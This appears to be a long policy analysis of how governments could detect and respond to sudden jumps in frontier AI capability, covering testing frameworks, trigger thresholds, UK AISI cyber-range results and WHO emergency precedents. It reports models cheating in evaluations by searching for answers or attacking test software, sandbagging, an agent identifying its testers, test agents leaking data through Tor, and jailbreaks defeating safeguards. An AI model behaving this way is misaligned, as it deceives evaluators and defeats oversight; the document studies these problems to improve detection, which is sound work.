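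Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". That is true once a model is on sale, because the NSA can test it as any other customer could. His complaint matters less before release, because the NSA can't benchmark a model it doesn't have.

A larger weakness is that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not reach the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risk. It adds that storing details about the models in federal systems could attract thieves.

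### The framework that officials would not publish

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. On 4 August they presented it to a few large companies at the White House. Axios reported that the companies could not photograph or scan the document, so they partly relied on memory afterwards. Outsiders know about the framework through people who were briefed.

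According to Axios, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. One source summarised the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Companies heard that they should submit models as close to release as possible. Officials from several offices take part in the review, during which the models stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses them. The framework also limits employees' access to the models. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, though the wording could equally refer to government employees.

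Preferring to test nearly finished models is a mistake for early warning, because the developer may already have used the model for weeks that defenders could have spent preparing. A unit would do better to ask for a quick test of an early version and a full test near release. The later test makes sense for reviewing the product that customers will get, since an early version may behave differently.

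It is also hard to tell how far the programme has got. In late August an NSA deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that this did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that companies had begun to submit models. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a good deal to UK AISI.

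### Whether it is licensing in secret

Critics on both left and right say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases the same charge on events outside the framework. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, which would have been hard to refuse after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

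In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the President to publish the framework. They accepted that he might withhold some parts for security, but wanted him to release the standards, structure and operating details. They also argued that sharing the document only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' hold on the market.

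The administration's main answer is the text of the order, which keeps the scheme voluntary and forbids reading it as licensing. On secrecy, an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official also said the government was talking to many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in August that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. He wants a flexible structure that lets government and companies exchange information and respond quickly.

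The critics have the better case about June and July, when companies needed the government's agreement to sell their models widely, whatever the order said. There is less evidence about the period since August because outsiders don't know whether officials have asked to delay or restrict a model under the framework. The answer affects detection as well as liberty, because if a worrying test result can hold up a product, its developer has a reason to test less thoroughly or to send a weaker version.

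Secrecy also directly reduces the information the unit receives. Semafor reported that companies that missed the briefing may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. A smaller developer could be the next to produce a jump. Officials could publish the entry conditions, contact point and confidentiality rules while keeping the test questions and scores secret.

### Models used only inside a company

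The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release. A model that a company builds for its own researchers has no release date, so nothing in the order prompts a review, though the company may ask whether the model is covered. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and a company that used AI to speed up its own research would have good commercial reasons not to release its best system.

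Outsiders have very little evidence of a capability jump before a developer releases the model. Public benchmarks don't include it, customers can't report problems with it, and testers need an invitation. The remaining sources are employees, unusual use of computing power, intelligence work and, if the model escapes, the people it harms. A better rule would start the access period when a company first gives the model to more than a small test team, which in Anthropic's case would have been late February. The rule would also need a capability test so that it doesn't cover every minor experiment.

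### Open-weight and foreign models

The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. The administration wants American open models to become the world's first choice. But the framework therefore misses some of the models Washington worries about most, which are open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China.

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026, covering their abilities and security flaws. Testers can remove the safeguards, train the model further and keep trying for months, while the owner of a closed model can refuse all of this. Open-weight releases are therefore the easiest jumps for the unit to measure, although they are also the hardest to do anything about. The unit should have machines reserved and tests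 loaded so that a first result is ready within a day.

Testing a Chinese model after release does not show what its developer is using internally. To learn that, a government has to rely on spies, intercepted messages, defectors and the public writing of the company's researchers. Intelligence collection is also one of the few ways to learn that somebody has stolen a model's parameters, if the thief talks about it or starts to use them. It can provide the earliest warning, but coverage is patchy, and it may be hard to tell whether a report reflects a real advance or boasting.

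Intelligence agencies may withhold a warning because they want the capability for themselves or because sharing the warning could expose its source. The established practice of using tear lines could partly address the risk to sources. A tear line is a short version of a secret report, included in the report itself, that omits sources and methods so recipients can pass it on. An agency could write one for every report of a possible jump, before anyone asks for it.

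### Chips and cloud computing

Data on computing power can reveal a frontier model before it exists. Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and the firms that sell the chips or rent out the data centres know roughly who has them. The duration of a run is

T = C / (n × s)

where C is the number of operations, n the number of chips and s the useful operations per chip per second. Take the 10²⁶ operations that earlier proposals used as a threshold, and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each delivering about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run lasts 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 20,000 chips it takes nearly five months. A cloud provider could notice such a customer in the first few days and tell the unit that a large model was on its way.

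This method misses some jumps. Better elicitation can produce a large gain for less than 1% of the original training compute. By the same arithmetic, that is under seven hours of work on the bigger cluster, and nobody could tell it apart from ordinary use. Compute data also can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size, and they miss efficiency gains that let a smaller run match a larger one. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, which would have covered only some developers.

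So a unit should use compute data to work out when to expect new frontier models and from which developers. It can then arrange testers, question those developers and direct intelligence collection to the right place.

### What cyber defenders notice

Security companies, software maintainers and network operators see the results when somebody uses a new capability. They may notice attackers exploiting a flaw hours rather than weeks after its disclosure, or one intruder working on hundreds of networks at once. In the Hugging Face case, defenders raised the alarm before OpenAI did. Executive Order 14409 adds a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies are to pool reports of newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. A sudden rise in serious, confirmed flaws would show up there early.

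These signals come late, since by then someone has the capability and is using it. They are also ambiguous, like the rise in recorded flaws after April. For example, an AI agent is hard to tell from a fast human with good scripts. In 2024 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tried to do this with decoy servers containing hidden instructions that a language model might obey and a person would ignore. The researchers also measured how quickly the intruder answered. They found only a handful of likely AI agents among millions of attempted attacks. Running such decoys continuously would be cheap, and a sharp increase in that count would justify a phone call.

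Biology has no comparable network of defenders. Companies that make DNA to order can flag a suspicious request, but a model that explains a dangerous technique leaves no trace on anyone else's computer.

### Benchmarks and forecasts

Public benchmarks are the cheapest source but usually the last to show a jump, because most scores appear only when a model is released. They also go out of date, as several had by the time testers used them to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test.

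Benchmarks are still needed because a jump is a departure from what people expected, and someone has to record those expectations. A unit could ask forecasters each quarter for a 90% range for the best score on each of about ten difficult tests. A result above the range would be a signal even if nobody had yet found a dangerous use for the model. About one result in twenty should land above a well-judged range by chance, so with ten tests the unit should expect a false alarm about every other quarter. If it never gets one, the forecasters are probably making their ranges too wide.

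### An illustrative watch list

Several weak sources can make a fairly strong one. If three sources each have a 40% chance of revealing a jump within a month, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But sources often fail together. Public benchmarks, open-weight testing and most cyber defenders would all miss a model that never leaves its developer, so adding another benchmark would not help. A unit should therefore check that it has at least two sources for each way a jump can arrive.

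The list below is an illustration and does not describe any existing office.

| Source | Reader and timing | Example of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Lead tester, the same day | A model completes an attack that no earlier model could |
| Open-weight releases | Duty tester, within 24 hours | A free model matches last quarter's best closed model |
| Independent evaluators | Duty officer, at any hour | A contractor finds the same breach at two companies |
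| Intelligence | Cleared officer, daily | A foreign group discusses stolen parameters |
| Chip and cloud data | Compute analyst, weekly | An unknown customer starts a run above 10²⁶ operations |
| Cyber defenders | Cyber officer, every shift | Attackers exploit new flaws within hours at several companies |
| Benchmarks and forecasts | Forecast analyst, weekly | A score above the 90% range |
| News, forums and the public inbox | Duty officer, hourly | A software maintainer complains of a strangely persistent contributor |

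Each reader has a named deputy. Any reader may send a signal marked "unverified" to the unit's director and to the testers at CAISI without asking a manager first. A manager may add a comment but may not hold the message back. GPHIN's analysts had no such rule in 2019.

Readers also file an entry when they find nothing, a practice polio programmes call zero reporting. It lets a supervisor tell whether a reader found nothing that week or didn't look.

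## Checking a signal and setting the trigger levels

Most signals on a watch list will be false alarms, so the unit can't treat each one as an emergency, but it also can't wait for certainty before acting. It needs a fast way to check claims, and it has to decide in advance how sure it must be before taking each step.

### Checking the claim

The unit starts by reproducing the result on the same version of the model, because one name can cover several versions. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version under the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. After 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so part of the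 difference between the versions may be luck.

A few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds three times in ten will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. One clean success usually matters more than its average success rate, because an attacker can keep trying.

Testers should run the same test, with the same budget, on the best models that people can already buy or download. If one of them does as well, the result does not show a new jump, though it may reveal an earlier one that everybody missed. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A unit that knew this would still have warned defenders, but it would have had little reason to restrict Anthropic alone.

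The next question is whether better elicitation would raise the result. The simplest way to improve elicitation is to give the model a bigger budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes as it works. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, at an 80% success rate, the best models could finish cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a unit that tested with a smaller budget would have wrongly reported that no model could do it.

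Testers should therefore keep raising the token budget until the score stops improving. If their money runs out first, they should report the score as a minimum. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off early.

Finally, the unit estimates who could use the capability, which depends on its price, the skill it requires and whether safeguards prevent its use. UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but testers could overcome the refusals by repeating the request, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

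Checking a signal can itself be dangerous. The agents that attacked real targets during UK AISI's July tests had internet access because the testers wanted realistic conditions. The institute found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. A unit should run its first reproduction offline and connect the model to the internet only if the claim depends on it.

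### Why one positive test is not enough

Suppose 2% of the signals that reach the testers are real jumps. The test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects nine real jumps in ten, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of the signals that are not real. The chance that a positive result is right is

P = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

where p is the share of signals that are real. This gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. The reason is easier to see with 1,000 signals:

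| | Real jumps | Not real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signals | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Positive on one test | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Positive on two independent tests | 16 | 2 or 3 | 87% |

The test is fairly good, but it still produces many false alarms because it is applied to 980 false signals and only 20 real jumps. A second independent test of the same quality removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses some real jumps. About four of the 20 fail at least one test, so a unit that waited for two positives before acting would ignore about a fifth of the real jumps.

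The probability assigned before the test matters as much as the test itself. A developer who calls with logs of its own model's behaviour is far more credible than a forum post. If 30% of such calls are real, one positive test raises the probability to 89%. A unit should record how often each source has been right, so that it can replace guesses like 2% and 30% with its own figures.

### When tests share a flaw

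The 87% figure assumes that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If half of the 49 false positives instead come from a cause that produces a false positive on both tests, such as answers that have leaked onto the internet, the second test will repeat about 26 of the 49, and a double positive will be correct only about 39% of the time.

Cheating is one such cause. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to get the answer by breaking the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. The Decoder reports that the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Asking the models was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less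 than half of the time.

UK AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results, and it knows of no cheating that has done so. Reading by hand takes time, and a response unit will have little of it. Cheating badly affected the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

A second test should use different questions, a different network and a different scoring method, and another team should run it. A human expert should also follow the record of one successful attack and repeat the important steps by hand.

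A model that recognises a test might cause the opposite error by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, the agent identified UK AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's precautions. If sandbagging cut a test's sensitivity from 90% to 50%, a negative result would lower the probability of a jump from 2% to only about 1%, instead of to 0.2%. Running a similar test again would hardly help, because the model would probably recognise that one too.

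In late 2025 UK AISI published an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Further training on a correct solution recovered hidden ability most consistently, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. A rapid response unit can tolerate this fault because it mainly needs to know what the model can do. Logs of the developer's own everyday use of the model are another good check, because that use doesn't look like a test.

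### When to act

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, r the share of that loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. If the government does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If it acts, it pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is better when

C + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × r × L > C

A measure therefore becomes worthwhile when the probability reaches C / (r × L). This threshold rises with the measure's cost, so a single trigger would be wrong for most measures.

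Suppose a model might break into hospital and power company networks and cause a loss of $10 billion. A confidential warning that makes security teams work an extra night costs $2 million and averts 5% of the loss, or $500 million. It is worth sending if the probability of the loss is above 0.4% (2 million / 500 million). Delaying the model's release for a month costs $2 billion, including the benefits that users go without, and averts half of the loss, or $5 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the probability is above 40% (2 billion / 5 billion). The table adds a measure between the two. All the figures are invented.

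| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Probability needed | Unchecked signal (2%) | One positive (27%) | Two positives (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn security teams | $2 million | 5% | 0.4% | Act | Act | Act |
| Give defenders early access and help with repairs | $100 million | 20% | 5% | Wait | Act | Act |
| Delay release by a month | $2 billion | 50% | 40% | Wait | Wait | Act |

If the two tests share a flaw and the true probability is 39%, the delay is no longer quite justified. Whether a company keeps its product on the market can therefore depend on the quality of the second test.

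The share of the loss that a measure averts, r, falls over time and with overuse. A delay does nothing once the model has leaked. If r for the delay dropped from 50% to 20% while testers worked on a second confirmation, the government would need to be 100% sure before acting. Security teams will stop reading warnings if 49 in 50 are false. If the warning's effect dropped from 5% of the loss to 0.5%, the probability needed would rise to 4%, and the unit should wait for one positive test before sending the warning widely.

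Nobody can estimate the loss, L, well, especially for events that kill people, and officials could choose a figure to get the answer they want. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying what officials disagree about than for making the decision. If the decision is the same for a loss of $1 billion and a loss of $100 billion, they don't need to agree on the loss. C should include the less obvious harms of a false alarm, such as a developer's reluctance to report the next jump.

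Some preparations pass the rule in almost any future. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, rated capabilities a government might need against a range of AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every strategy they tried. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. But the reasoning is sound, because a government can agree on cheap, widely useful steps and take them without first agreeing on p or L.

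### What should set off a trigger

A trigger can depend on a test score, expert judgement, a count of incidents, or a measure of computing power or research speed, and each of these fails in a different way.

| Trigger | How people could game it | How late it is | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Train for the test, or submit a weaker version | Days, if the test already exists | Some, from cheating and leaked answers |
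| Expert judgement | Lobby the experts or choose friendly ones | Hours to days | Vary with the panel |
| Incident count | Fail to report | Months | Few, but the cause is often unclear |
| Training compute | Split or relabel a run, or train more efficiently | Early, before the model exists | Many |
| Research speed | Choose which figures to share | Early, if companies share them promptly | Unknown |

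Test scores are the most precise signal, but a score is hard to interpret without the model version, token budget and tools that produced it. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in one UK AISI suite every time, even with a small token budget, so a threshold on that suite could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

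Experts can weigh evidence that no test covers, and a developer can't train a model to satisfy them. But experts can be surprised, as UK AISI's staff were in November, and they can lean towards the view of whoever appointed them. Asking each expert for a written probability before they confer would reduce the pressure to agree.

Incident counts arrive far too late to trigger a rapid response, although they look objective. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates through the summer, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September. In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks to come, and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts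 still had not seen it in the attack figures. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

That announcement came 231 days after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. Even then, the count was weak evidence about frontier models, because Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, largely with widely available hacking software and cheap open models or illegally resold access. A unit should use incident counts to confirm that a danger has spread, but should not wait for them before acting.

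Compute thresholds give early notice of a large training run, but most large runs produce no emergency, and better elicitation can raise a model's capabilities without another large run. Crossing a threshold is therefore a reason to schedule a test.

Measures of research speed are meant to show whether AI systems are accelerating their own development. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. However, there is no agreement on how to interpret measures of speed. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models began a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speedup as of August.

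Even a single institute's estimates change with its method. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the figure at 4.7 months. When it gave recent models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the trend was about 60% steeper. A research-speed trigger would have to fix the token budget in advance, because officials could otherwise get almost any result they wanted by changing it.

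The simplest way to combine these triggers is to let any one of them start a minor step but require two of different kinds for a major one. A developer may be able to game a test, but it will find it harder to game both a test and a panel of experts.

### Developers' own thresholds

Frontier developers have published thresholds for years, but the thresholds measure different things. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025 set one of its thresholds at a model that cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed the subject for continued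 study.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds differ substantially. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold by breaking into a bank unaided, or Google DeepMind's by making a mediocre human attacker much cheaper to employ, even if it could do little alone. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's Astra models show how this works in practice. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model. It later released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model scored perfectly on the public benchmark ExploitBench and had found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems.

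Results from outside tests were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". UK AISI concluded in December that its own results supported the Critical rating.

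These findings are compatible because they concern different halves of OpenAI's definition. Irregular's findings leave room for doubt about whether the model can exploit flaws of every severity in many hardened systems. UK AISI's test is evidence that the model can attack a hardened target when given a broad goal, though a network without human defenders may not count as hardened. Two competent testers could apply this definition and disagree without either making a mistake.

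A government should therefore base its triggers on results that its own testers can check. Developers' ratings are still useful as signals. Suppose a rule had started low-burden steps whenever a company said it could not rule out that a model had reached the company's own threshold. That rule would have applied to Astra in August, at least three months before UK AISI published its result. The burden would have to stay low, because if such a statement led directly to restrictions, companies would soon find ways to conclude that their models were below the threshold.

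### Public or secret triggers

A developer can adjust to a published test by training a model to score just below the threshold, or by splitting a worrying ability between two products. This is the best reason for secrecy, and it partly justifies the classified US cyber threshold. The published questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations don't have this problem, because a virus can't adjust to them.

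Secret triggers cause different problems. Developers can't plan for them. Outsiders can't tell whether officials applied the same trigger levels to a favoured company as to an unpopular one, a serious matter after the dispute over the evidence behind the June order against Anthropic. Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to do nothing, since nobody else will know that a trigger required them to act.

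The government can publish the questions, the levels, the steps and the officials responsible, while keeping the test networks and exact scores secret. To show that nobody has changed a secret threshold, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that sets it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. An inspector with the right clearance could check the document against the code after each decision. Once models routinely solve a test, the unit can publish it, because there is little reason left to keep it secret.

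### An illustrative three-level scheme

Graded schemes already exist. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in which "yellow lines" give early warning and "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI have four levels of incident severity. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when they might reach it, which gives officials time to prepare.

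The scheme below adapts the four questions of Annex 2 to AI. It is an illustration for a response unit, and no government uses it.

| Question | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Is the capability serious? | The model could disable an essential service with little human help, or substantially help a novice to make a weapon that could kill many people |
| Is it unexpected? | The score is above the forecasters' 90% range, or the model completes a test that no available model can |
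| Could it spread soon? | People outside the developer could use it without working safeguards within 60 days |
| Are defenders unready? | They need more time to protect themselves than they are likely to have |

Under Annex 2, a state must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions. For AI, one of those two must be the question about seriousness, because models regularly do unexpected things that spread quickly but threaten nobody, such as proving a theorem.

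| Level | Condition | Named step |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One yes, on unchecked information | The duty officer tells the national cyber or health agency in confidence, and the lead tester starts reproducing the result within 24 hours |
| Alert | Yes to seriousness and one other question, with one reproduced result | The unit's director warns the affected sectors within 12 hours and asks the developer to give defenders access |
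| Emergency | Four yeses, with positives from two different kinds of test, or serious harm already under way | The director puts the question of a declaration to the responsible official within two hours |

An answer of "unknown" counts as yes for a watch or an alert, so that a developer can't keep the level down by withholding information, but not for an emergency, so that officials can't declare one out of ignorance. A theft of model parameters or a loss of control starts at alert without going through the questions. A watch ends after 14 days and an alert after 30 unless the director renews it in writing and gives reasons.

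The levels roughly follow the earlier calculation. A watch requires little more than staff time. An alert follows one positive result, when the benefits of giving defenders early access outweigh the drawbacks. The most burdensome measures become a serious option only after two positive results.

### The scheme and the UK AISI cyber results

UK AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks) are a good trial for the scheme because the same institute tested several generations of models within eight months.

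| Published | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones, 6 of 10. Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy, 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy, 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was an easy target, with no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The result showed that the model could take over small, weakly defended company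 networks, but not how it would perform against better-defended ones.

Zero Energy was meant to answer that. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the design. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The models began with a connection to the network but no passwords for its main systems. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator account. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

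GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At these prices, a unit could repeat the test a dozen times in parallel for about $2,000 and have most of the results within a day. Building the range takes longer than running the test, so the unit needs its next test ready before a model makes the current one too easy.

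The test had important limits:

- The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company.
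- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router fault is the most troubling because it let the models skip part of the intended attack, and these runs don't show how often they would have succeeded without it. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range, so the gain between generations is large even if the absolute level is uncertain. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result is of little help in judging whether they meet thresholds like Google DeepMind's.

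Applied to these results, the four questions give the following answers:

| Question | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-6.2 Astra, December |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | Yes, many essential services have weak networks | Yes, and better defended networks are now at risk |
| Unexpected? | Yes, the first model to complete the range | Yes, the institute had expected the range to last much longer |
| Could it spread soon? | Probably not without safeguards, since only selected organisations had it | Disputed |
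| Defenders unready? | Yes | Yes |
| Level | Alert | Alert, or emergency if the safeguards fail |

In April, three yes answers and a reproduced result would have led the director to warn sectors beyond banking and ask Anthropic to give defenders wider access. GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, soon went on general sale, but with safeguards, so the level would have depended on how well those worked.

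The same question decides the level in December. GPT-6.2 Astra is on general sale, and if its safeguards hold, most people can't use the capabilities UK AISI measured. Based on the four-to-seven-month gap, open models would catch up between March and June 2027, outside the 60-day window. But AISI warns that the gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. The safeguards may also fail. In February AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request, and it worked against the best-defended systems. A unit making this choice should spend its next day attacking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, because it would learn more from that than from another run on Zero Energy. If the safeguards failed, it would also want a second kind of test on GPT-6.2 Astra itself, since Irregular's results are for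 the earlier model.

The public response was slower than the illustrative scheme would allow. According to Constantin, the institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and the institute published its results on 1 December. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience. Officials may have warned some operators privately before then. Under the scheme, the director would have had to warn the affected sectors by 14 November, before the launch and 17 days before the results were published.

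## Declaring an emergency: who decides and on whose advice

Once a signal reaches the emergency level, the unit's director asks one official to decide whether to declare an emergency. Governments have very little practice making this decision for AI. WHO's Directors-General have been deciding whether to declare disease emergencies since 2009, usually on the advice of outside experts, and critics have accused them of declaring too early, too late and for the wrong reasons.

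### The record since 2009

Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs, none of them in 2025. The table also includes MERS, a coronavirus disease that was never declared a PHEIC.

| Event | First signal | Notification or confirmation | Committee meetings before the decision | Declared | Known cases then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Early April 2009, Mexico | 18 April, by the US | 1 | 25 April 2009 | A few dozen confirmed |
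| Polio | 2013, virus reaching polio-free countries | Routine reports | 1 | 5 May 2014 | 68 that year |
| Ebola, West Africa | January 2014, deaths in a Guinean village | 23 March | 1 | 8 August 2014 | 1,711 |
| Zika | Autumn 2015, more Brazilian babies with small heads | Late October | 1 | 1 February 2016 | Over 4,000 suspected in babies |
| Ebola, Congo | Late July 2018 | 1 August | 4 | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 |
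| COVID-19 | 30 December 2019 | 3 January | 2 | 30 January 2020 | 7,818 |
| Mpox | Early May 2022, a patient in Britain | 7 May | 2 | 23 July 2022 | About 17,000 |
| Mpox, new variant | September 2023, eastern Congo | Reports through 2023 and 2024 | 1 | 14 August 2024 | About 15,600 that year |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 5 May 2026, Congo | 15 May | 0 | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |
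| MERS | September 2012 | September 2012 | 10 | Never | About 1,500 at the last meeting |

The time from notification to declaration ranges from two days in 2026 to 350 days for the Congo outbreak of 2018. A committee doesn't have to be slow, since in 2009 the WHO's committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

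Declining to declare an emergency can also be right. The MERS committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and advised against a declaration each time, because the virus spread mainly inside hospitals and died out elsewhere. It had killed 876 people by May 2020 but never caused a wider epidemic.

### Ebola in West Africa

A young boy in the Guinean village of Meliandou fell ill in December 2013. Local health workers reported a cluster of deaths in January, but the first investigators suspected cholera. A French laboratory identified Ebola in March, and Guinea notified WHO on the 23rd. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, called the epidemic unprecedented at the end of the month. WHO declared an emergency 138 days after the notification.

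WHO's leaders had considered a declaration and decided against it. In June 2014 a senior official regarded a declaration as a last resort, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. A memo to the Director-General, Margaret Chan, said that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". Officials worried about angering the affected governments, damaging their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca.

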